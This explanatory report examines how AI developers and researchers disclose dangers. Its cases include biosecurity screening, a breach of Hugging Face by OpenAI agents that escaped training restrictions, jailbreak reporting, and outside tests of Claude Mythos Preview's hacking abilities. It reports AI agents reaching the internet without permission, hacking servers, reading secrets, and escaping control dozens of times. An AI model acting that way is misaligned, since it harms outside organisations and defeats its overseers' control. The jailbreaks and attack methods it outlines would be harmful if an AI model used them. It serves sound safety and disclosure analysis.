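The team first warned people who could fix the screening, including software providers, DNA manufacturers, biosecurity organisations and the US government. The providers worked with the researchers on patches, and the team described the project in a preprint in December 2024. *Science* published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, on 2 October 2025. By then, the upgraded software caught on average about 97% of the altered sequences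 most likely to work as toxins.

Even after the patch, the team released the sensitive data and code only through the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit that reviews each request for access. It sorts the material by hazard, and approved researchers sign an agreement about how they will use it. The organisation can also release material once the danger has passed.

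Wittmann and colleagues combined delay, redaction and tiered access. The delay gave the providers time to write patches, the redacted study let the rest of the field learn from the problem, and tiered access let qualified scientists check the results. The case is unusually favourable because a few software providers could improve screening for much of the industry, and there was no sign that attackers knew of the weakness. The patches still missed about 3% of the most worrying sequences, and they cannot protect against a manufacturer that doesn't screen its orders.

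### Models that stay inside the company

These warnings concerned tools that people outside the researchers' organisations could obtain or build. An AI developer may also have a dangerous model that it has not released. In January 2025, METR argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that testing a model just before its release comes too late if someone has already stolen it, an employee has misused it or it has pursued goals that nobody gave it.

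METR compared developing dangerous AI models to work on dangerous germs, for which governments require strict security long before anyone has a product to sell. It argued that if a company's secret model endangers the public, the public deserves to know how the company is controlling the risk. METR asked companies to test earlier, to publish how they will decide when to disclose a dangerous capability, and to protect employees who report that the company is breaking its own rules. It did not ask for immediate publication. Keeping a model's existence quiet gives it some protection from thieves, and responsible security researchers also wait before announcing a newly discovered software flaw.

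In August 2026, an Anthropic risk report described an unreleased "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the model was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks, though by less than Mythos had improved on Claude Opus 4.6 earlier in the year. Anthropic's staff used both models heavily for coding, data generation and agentic work. The company had no plans to release Model 2 and told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to sell.

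In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that a misaligned model, one pursuing aims its developer did not intend, would cause serious harm. It changed the estimate from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It was also less confident in the estimate than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models. Publishing this was more informative than saying nothing about a model that might never have reached the public. But readers learned of Model 2 when it was already in heavy use, and they had to rely on Anthropic's less certain risk estimate.

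The July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, best supports METR's argument. The OpenAI model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so a rule that applied only to models intended for release would not have covered it.

### How OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face was the first to tell the public, announcing on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its servers. It did not know which model was behind the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Five days later OpenAI said the models were its own. It gave a fuller chronology in August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

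| Date in 2026 | Who learned what |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent reach the internet without permission during training |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage. The leaders in charge do not grasp the significance of what the team saw in May |
| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public about an attack by unidentified AI agents |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring raises an alert |
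| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators connect the activity to the attack on Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, tells the public |
| 28 July | OpenAI says its models also used accounts on four other services, and that it is notifying service owners |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

OpenAI told the public within about a day of working out what had happened, rather than waiting weeks for a complete account. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was sharing them to help defenders understand what models could now do. It reported a zero-day privately to the maker of the affected software and did not name the product publicly until the following week. It also helped Hugging Face with its investigation and gave the company access to OpenAI's models for its own defence.

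The speed of the first announcement made it less accurate. It called the unnamed model "pre-release", which suggested an upcoming product, and OpenAI had to explain a week later that the model was an internal prototype. The announcement also did not mention the signs in May. On 23 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the incident because the investigation was continuing. Fortune (2026) reported the next day that AI executives were demanding more detail. Neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack.

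The August report supplied much of what was missing. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the report, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it and for letting outsiders write a separate report. But the August report came more than a month after the breach and three months after the first signs.

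The longest delay was inside OpenAI. In late May nobody had yet attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI had only a near miss to report, in which an agent got past a restriction without doing known harm outside. A report to other companies might have prompted them to check their own tests, which is why Kolt and colleagues wanted developers to share near misses. Anthropic and Meta both said after the breach that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. But OpenAI's own leaders had missed the importance of the near miss, so the company needed to communicate it properly internally before it could warn others.

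A coordinator could have helped in July, when Hugging Face knew that AI agents had attacked it and OpenAI had the records that could identify them. Nobody was responsible for asking every developer to check its logs, so nobody connected the attack to those records until OpenAI's own alarm went off, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. California law might not have required a report either. LawAI, a legal research institute, doubted that the breach met all the state's conditions for a reportable incident.

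OpenAI then had to explain another incident, in which its agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the incident did not fit neatly into the categories of the EU code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for such reports. On 16 September it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which describes the cases it will disclose and what each report will include, along with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) added in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

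The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI decides which cases qualify. California's attorney general sued the company in November over the breach and similar incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators the details. OpenAI replied that it had published two detailed reports, notified the affected organisations and created a disclosure framework, and that every major AI company faced the same problem. No court has yet tested the allegations, and "losing control" could cover anything from a trivial escape to a serious attack. If the figure is right, though, OpenAI has described only a small share of the cases to the public.

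### Outside researchers with nowhere to report

People outside the companies also find dangers, often by discovering a jailbreak, which is a way to get a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. The most serious are universal jailbreaks, which work on many kinds of harmful requests. A developer can usually block a jailbreak once it knows the method, so it has good reason to want the report.

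Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work in AI safety research, describe how hard it is to report a dangerous capability to a developer. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak in a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI. He emailed the company's address for safety problems and attached screenshots, including redacted evidence that the model had given clear steps for building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

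Someone who finds a software flaw can pressure an unresponsive vendor by threatening to publish it, but publishing a working jailbreak that gets weapons information from a model could help someone build a weapon. Looking for jailbreaks can also violate a developer's terms of use, and the legal protection that companies offer security researchers often doesn't cover jailbreaks.

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both run programmes that pay for findings related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and may need the company's permission to discuss a jailbreak even after it is fixed. The agreements do not clearly allow the researcher to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.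 The company also grades the severity of each finding using criteria the researcher cannot see.

Some secrecy is reasonable, since a jailbreak can do great harm before the developer blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this but object to secrecy agreements that last indefinitely. They would keep the full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. Researchers could also tell governments and other affected developers at any time. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find and report jailbreaks themselves, so they have an interest in the matter, but their proposal resembles what software companies have accepted for decades.

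Google rejects the comparison with software. It has said that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Google is right that blocking one prompt may leave many variants working, but that is a reason for a longer deadline. A feedback button gives a researcher no way to explain the method or find out whether anyone has read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute the premise, because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

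After an alleged jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch, Anthropic started a more open programme for reporting jailbreaks that make the model help with hacking. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and send it to other developers. The programme pays nothing and does not cover biological or chemical weapons, where Anthropic's stricter rules still apply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to government pressure rather than to the severity of the risks.

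A shared route for reporting AI flaws may be starting to form. In July 2026, researchers from six American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends these reports to CERT/CC, the coordinator for software flaws. CERT/CC cannot make developers reply, but it can notify several of them about the same jailbreak, which a researcher bound to one company's programme may not be free to do.

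## Claude Mythos Preview: a restricted release and what outside tests found

A jailbreak report comes after customers have the model. With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried to act earlier by giving the model to defenders before the company expected attackers to have one as good at hacking. Outsiders have had eight months to test Anthropic's specific claims about what the model had found and done.

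### The announcement of 7 April 2026

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview through a data leak in March (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). Anthropic officially announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026), writing that it had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model's hacking skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, not from specific training, so Anthropic expected other developers' models to acquire it before long. The company did not plan to offer Mythos Preview to the public.

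Anthropic instead gave the model to members of Project Glasswing. Eleven organisations joined Anthropic at the launch, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Cisco, Broadcom, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, and the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike. More than 40 other unnamed organisations also received access because they build or maintain critical software. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch, and Anthropic had been discussing it with US officials. The company offered participants up to $100 million in free use, gave $4 million to open-source security groups, and promised to report publicly within 90 days.

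### What Anthropic published and what it held back

On the same day, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) described how Anthropic had tested the model. The researchers put a program and its source code in an environment cut off from the internet and asked Mythos Preview to find a security flaw. The model first rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. Many copies then searched different files, starting with the most promising, and ran the program to test their guesses. Another copy reviewed each report and discarded the trivial ones. Human contractors checked the most serious findings before Anthropic sent them to maintainers.

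The researchers described a few flaws in full. One, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD, let anyone on the internet take complete control of a server running its file-sharing service. Mythos Preview found it and wrote a working attack with no human help after the first request. Another, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash machines remotely. Mythos Preview found it over a thousand runs that together cost less than $20,000.

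Carlini and colleagues also recorded failures. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because the kernel's other defences blocked its attempts. It did give an ordinary user full control of a Linux machine.

Anthropic withheld almost everything else because more than 99% of the flaws had no patch yet. To let readers check some of its claims later, it published 15 cryptographic hashes, which are short strings computed from files. Nobody can feasibly recover a file from its hash or produce a different file with the same hash. Anthropic promised to release each file within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the maintainer. Readers could then recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had that exact file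 in April.

Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a sealed file might be empty, so its hash is evidence of a flaw only once the file is opened. All 15 files were still sealed in mid-July, which the deadline allowed. Even when opened, 15 documents could not establish a claim about thousands of flaws.

Anthropic later applied the method on a much larger scale. By 2 November its public ledger held 7,349 hashes, and the company was publishing details of each flaw once the private period ended. *About this dashboard* (Anthropic, 2026) explains how to download the original record and check it against its hash. The published flaws include some in OpenSSL, nginx, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel, which much of the internet relies on. The complaint that Anthropic had listed few confirmed flaws was fair in April but is now out of date.

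### Thousands of severe flaws

In April, outsiders had little evidence for checking the main claim. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, noted that the 244-page system card contained no count of zero-days and no list of flaws. About a week after the launch, the security company VulnCheck searched public records and found 40 flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which was explicitly credited to Glasswing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objected that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate, the share of reported flaws that turn out not to be real. She also wanted a comparison with existing security tools and argued that withholding the model kept experts from validating the claims.

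Tom's Hardware objected that the claim of "thousands" of flaws rested on just 198 manual reviews, in which contractors' severity ratings matched the model's exactly 89% of the time. The way the sample was chosen was a bigger weakness than its size. Anthropic sent its reviewers the most severe findings first, whereas a random sample of 198 would have been large enough for a rough estimate, with a margin of error of four or five percentage points.

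The company published much better figures on 22 May, in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, of which it rated 6,202 high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real and confirmed 1,094, or 62.4%, as high or critical. If the same share held for all 6,202, nearly 3,900 would be high or critical.

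By November Anthropic (2026) was reporting these totals on its dashboard:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude reports a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic or a firm reports it to the maintainer | 5,087 |
| The maintainer responds | 3,635 |
| The maintainer patches it | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without an outside check, so the stages do not form a single sequence. The totals also include findings by other Claude models since November 2025, so they do not show how many of the flaws Mythos Preview found.

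About 94% of the reviewed findings were real, which largely answers Khlaaf's question about false positives. However, Anthropic pays the firms, and it counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported the flaw or the maintainer sees no need to fix it. The company has not published the comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf wanted. The closest example is FFmpeg, a video library in which Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that automated testing tools had missed despite running the faulty line five million times.

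The severity ratings have held up less well. In May, reviewers rated only 69% of the flaws they confirmed as real high or critical, although the model had put all of them in those categories. Maintainers were stricter. About five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had assessed. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way.

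Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, also found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched flaws when its ledger showed only 202. The ledger also listed 245 withdrawn findings, which made him doubt the reported accuracy. But withdrawals are a poor measure of false alarms, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when somebody else has already reported the flaw or when an edit to the record produces a new hash. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its totals after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of its own findings.

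The claim that Claude models found thousands of real flaws is therefore confirmed. Reviewers had confirmed more than a thousand as severe by May, and several thousand is a reasonable estimate, but the model's ratings overstated the severity of its findings. The Glasswing partners' results are still mostly unchecked. Anthropic reported in May that the partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, but outsiders cannot examine most of that code.

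### What maintainers reported

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool built into a vast number of other products. He announced the result of a Mythos scan in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), stressing that "vulnerability" was singular. According to Garrity, the scan produced five findings: three false alarms, one bug with no security consequences, and one genuine vulnerability.

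SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* reports that a community effort after the Mythos scan found 18 more flaws in curl, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. One had been in the code for 25 years, so it was present when Mythos scanned it. These findings undermine the explanation that curl had little left to find because volunteers and other AI tools had already examined it thoroughly.

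Mozilla had the opposite experience, finding and fixing 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than that of human testers. Both companies' figures appear in Anthropic's May report, and Anthropic had an obvious reason to choose the partners with the most impressive results. Mozilla's figure is still harder to exaggerate than a count of suspected flaws, because Mozilla had to write a fix for each one.

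A browser is much larger and more complicated than curl, so it can contain many more flaws. The results suggest that Mythos Preview finds many flaws in some programs and misses many in others, so a maintainer who gets a short list from it can't assume the code is safe.

By May, maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the low number "weird" and found the data suspicious (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while refusing to release details.

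Anthropic gave three explanations: most maintainers were still within the 90 days they had to produce a patch, some had fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Several had asked the company to slow down. The first explanation is now much less convincing. By November maintainers had patched 629 flaws in total, although Anthropic had sent them 1,129 reports before 22 May, counting only the unvetted ones. Overwork is the more likely cause, since many maintainers are volunteers and a patch for a severe flaw takes about two weeks on average.

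Outside firms had confirmed most of the flaws they reviewed, so slow patching isn't evidence that the flaws were imaginary. But it weakens the case for the restricted release, which was supposed to give defenders time to fix them. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that some findings sat in the queue long enough for other people to find the same flaws.

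### Attacks on browsers

Anthropic's more alarming claim was that Mythos Preview could write working attacks, since a flaw is dangerous only if somebody can use it. In its clearest example, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

Carlini and colleagues explained in a footnote that the target was a test program imitating part of Firefox, without the browser's sandbox. Someone attacking the real browser would also have to get past the sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. The AI critic Gary Marcus raised this as his first objection in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He regarded the result as a proof of concept rather than an immediate threat.

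Marcus was right about the Firefox test, but Anthropic had also claimed that Mythos Preview wrote complete attacks that escaped browser sandboxes, in one case by combining four flaws. None of the browser flaws had been patched in April, so the company only outlined the attacks and published hashes for two of them.

University researchers Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley have since tested part of the claim with ExploitBench, a benchmark they built and on which Astra later scored 100%. It tests whether models can exploit 41 flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome, with V8's internal sandbox switched on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running arbitrary code inside the V8 process, on 21 of the 41 flaws. The only other model to reach that level did so on two, with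 the help of specialised software. Cheng and colleagues work at Anthropic and ran the Claude trials themselves, but Lee and Brumley checked the results and transcripts.

A second academic benchmark, ExploitGym, covers 898 known flaws in a wider range of software. With security protections off and two hours per task, Mythos Preview wrote a working attack using the intended flaw on 157 tasks, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these trials too.

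Outside tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at writing attacks, including against at least one real browser defence. Taking over a V8 process is roughly like controlling one browser tab, and an attacker would need to get further to control the computer. The tests did not check the complete browser attacks that Anthropic described in April.

### Attacks on simulated networks

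To break into an organisation, an attacker needs more than one flaw and has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and permissions on the way. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on this kind of attack in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each exercise tests a skill in isolation, so AISI also used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". An attack on it takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

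Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and it did so in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the part involving ordinary office computers rather than the control systems. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving near that limit.

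The networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and little software for detecting intruders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could independently attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

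AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview and reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The first version had finished The Last Ones in three of ten, but with so few attempts, the improvement could partly be luck. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in three of ten, so Anthropic's lead in this kind of attack was brief.

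Before these two models appeared, AISI had estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. Both models beat that trend by a wide margin, but their exact scores are unreliable because they solved nearly all the longest tasks in the set.

The US National Security Agency used Mythos in a controlled exercise to probe its own classified networks. A viral story claimed that the model had hacked the agency, which seemed to show that it could break into a well-defended target. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* traced the story to a misreading of a remark by Senator Mark Warner. Mythos's ability to defeat alert defenders has still not been tested publicly, and AISI plans to add active defences to its future simulations.

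### Could smaller models have done the same?

Marcus's second objection was that freely available models could already do a fair amount of what Mythos did. If so, restricting Mythos would achieve little. The evidence came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws and therefore competes with Anthropic's approach. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE researcher Stanislav Fort, describes a test in which flaws were taken from Anthropic's announcement and the relevant code was cut out and shown to small, cheap models.

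All eight models detected the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model identified the whole chain of errors, while another labelled the code secure. Fort concluded that the surrounding system, which directs the search and checks the results, matters more than the model.

Fort acknowledged the experiment's main limit, which was that he gave each model the faulty function and some context, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the function among hundreds of files. A reader on X then showed one of the small models the corrected FreeBSD code, and it still reported a flaw. Fort repeated this test three times on each of six models, and only one classified the corrected code as safe every time.

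False alarms matter because almost all code is safe. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags a tenth of the safe functions will produce about 1,000 false alarms, and somebody has to check every one. AISLE's product has extra stages to filter these out, and the company says it has found more than 180 confirmed flaws in real software. Small models can clearly be useful to experts, but Fort's experiment did not have them search a whole program.

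Other security companies tried harder versions of the test. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, a whole file and eight attempts each to find the vulnerability. None produced a completely correct account of the OpenBSD flaw. The closest was Qwen 3.6-plus, which pointed to the right function every time but named it as the main problem only once. Vidoc Security split the code into chunks and gave GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 a standard review procedure. The company concluded that public models already had the abilities Anthropic was describing.

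These results differ mostly because the companies gave the models different amounts of help. The companies also all knew that a flaw was there, unlike Anthropic's team and the people who had overlooked the OpenBSD flaw for 27 years. Semgrep's *Mythos*, written by someone who used to research software attacks at MIT, makes a similar point, replying "But humans didn't" to people who said humans could have found the same flaws.

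Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. Fort asked his models to describe how they would attack FreeBSD, and several proposed plausible methods, but he did not ask them to build or run an attack. None proposed the method Mythos had used, splitting an oversized attack across several messages to the server. Fort accepted that a model of Mythos's class was stronger in this respect.

Schneier went further than Fort and wrote that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. The May benchmarks do not directly contradict him, because they measure how well a model exploits known flaws. But the jump in Mozilla's results from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview is hard to reconcile with his view. Marcus's third objection, that Mythos was only incrementally better than recent models, fits the results of AISI's network simulation, where GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, but not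 those of ExploitBench. Anthropic had reason to treat Mythos's ability to write attacks as new. News coverage that presented Mythos as the only model able to find flaws exaggerated, and Anthropic itself had advised defenders to start with the models they already had.

### Public release, suspension and wider access

On 2 June Anthropic expanded Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) it predicted that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. It also wrote that releasing models this capable to everyone would require very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

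One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, to the public. Its filters blocked risky requests in areas such as cybersecurity and biology and passed most of them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners received Mythos 5. Dianne Na Penn, a product executive at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company was now more confident in its guardrails, though they might block some harmless requests at first.

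The two statements are difficult to reconcile. Anthropic may have meant on 2 June that nobody could yet reliably separate legitimate security work from attacks, a problem Fable 5 avoided by blocking both. But the company did not explain this in its announcement, and readers who had just learned that adequate safeguards did not exist had little reason to expect a release within days.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the order came in a letter from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The order also blocked the UK's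 AISI, which had produced much of the best independent evidence about the model.

The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. The company reviewed a demonstration and wrote that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known flaws, which public models such as GPT-5.5 could find without a jailbreak. It added that testers, including the US government and AISI, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

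Anthropic had spent two months warning about Mythos's abilities and was now arguing that this use of a related model was harmless. The two positions are compatible if the jailbreak unlocked only simple tasks. But neither the government nor Anthropic had published the evidence when the models went offline, so outsiders could not tell whether the order was justified. In late June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported that Mythos was available again to some users after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" in Anthropic's work with the government. Bove's (2026) *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* reported that Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July.

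Anthropic next sought to give more defenders the benefits of Mythos without access to the model itself. On 21 August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Under this form of tiered access, customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot ask the model to write an attack. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who had stolen somebody else's code, so the protection depends partly on customers scanning only code they own. On the same day, Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to provide free use to groups that secure open-source software.

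On 6 October the company opened an expanded programme with three levels of access. Security professionals can apply, and Glasswing members moved into one of the levels. Six months after the launch, a programme for about 50 hand-picked organisations had become a standing system for deciding who may use a model's hacking capabilities.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Anthropic's forecast that rivals would soon catch up proved right, at least about its strongest competitor. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, three months after the forecast and five months after the Glasswing launch. In June, Axios had reported that two security evaluations found that Chinese systems matched the best US models on cybersecurity. Those findings are hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's large lead on ExploitBench a month earlier, but the evaluations may have tested different skills.

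On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, or buying access to other models from illicit resellers. The agency found their methods faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new. It judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

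The report supports the general warning that AI would make hacking cheaper and more common. Anthropic had written in April that attacks could become much more frequent once these skills spread. The report is weak evidence for the more dramatic part of the warning, that attackers would use AI to find unknown flaws in the world's most important software. If ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly every attack, few of the attacks can have depended on such flaws.

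It also cannot show whether the restricted release worked, because nobody can measure attacks that did not happen. Attackers who used cheap open models did not need Mythos, so restricting it would not have stopped them. An open release in April might have led to more serious attacks, and attackers might have targeted some of the flaws that Glasswing partners fixed. Most of the flaws that Anthropic reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November, and attackers with newer models can now look for the same ones.

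## How a warning of danger can serve as marketing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability, and in June it put a related model on sale. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Gary Marcus called this a familiar routine of "scare, hype, release" and pointed out that several of Anthropic's leaders had worked on OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019. The computer scientist and technology writer Cal Newport had been just as unimpressed in April. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he quoted a commentator who compared Anthropic's launches to Apple's yearly iPhone launches, except that "the product is existential dread". Newport advised people to discount AI companies' claims almost entirely until someone independent has checked them.

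Critics often call this kind of promotion "criti-hype". Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the word in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He was mainly criticizing academics and journalists outside the companies, who believed a company's inflated claims, presented the promise as a threat, and so advertised the product by accident. Later writers applied the word to the companies themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* used it for the AI industry's own talk of doom, and Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, defined it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". Unlike Vinsel, Jones alleges a deliberate tactic, which requires evidence about what the companies intend.

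Accusations like these usually claim that the warning is false, that the company does not believe it, and that the company profits from it. Theories about marketing address only the third claim, and critics have proposed several ways a company might profit.

### Danger as a sign of power

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes the most familiar argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and need it to be extraordinarily powerful. Serazio reasons that nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could cause human extinction, and that such a technology "can surely handle some work emails". He accepts that the risks may be real, but thinks the warnings help sell AI, "intentional or not".

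If Serazio is right, investors should treat warnings as good news. Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026) includes views from several investors and analysts in September, when Anthropic insiders were publicly discussing human extinction shortly before the company's planned stock-market listing. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence came closest to agreeing. He argued that if AI is that dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves, and that the publicity is "what you want" while courting investors. Naveen Sarma, an analyst at S&P, said the end of civilisation didn't come up in his meetings. The investor Paul Kedrosky reported that some people feared the warnings would backfire by prompting the White House to take a stake in the company. These are only a few opinions, and they differ.

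Marcus uses a cruder measure, noting that Anthropic's valuation "leapt up" after the Mythos warning. But the company's revenue also grew 14-fold in the second quarter of 2026, to more than $11.5 billion, according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), and investors would have paid more for a business growing that fast whatever it said about hacking.

Economists usually separate such effects with an event study, which compares a company's share price just after an announcement with the price expected from movements in the rest of the market. Nobody appears to have published one on warnings about dangerous AI. An ordinary event study of Anthropic is impossible for the Mythos announcement because the company's shares only began trading in November. Researchers could still study the listed companies that joined Project Glasswing, or the security firms that compete with Mythos.

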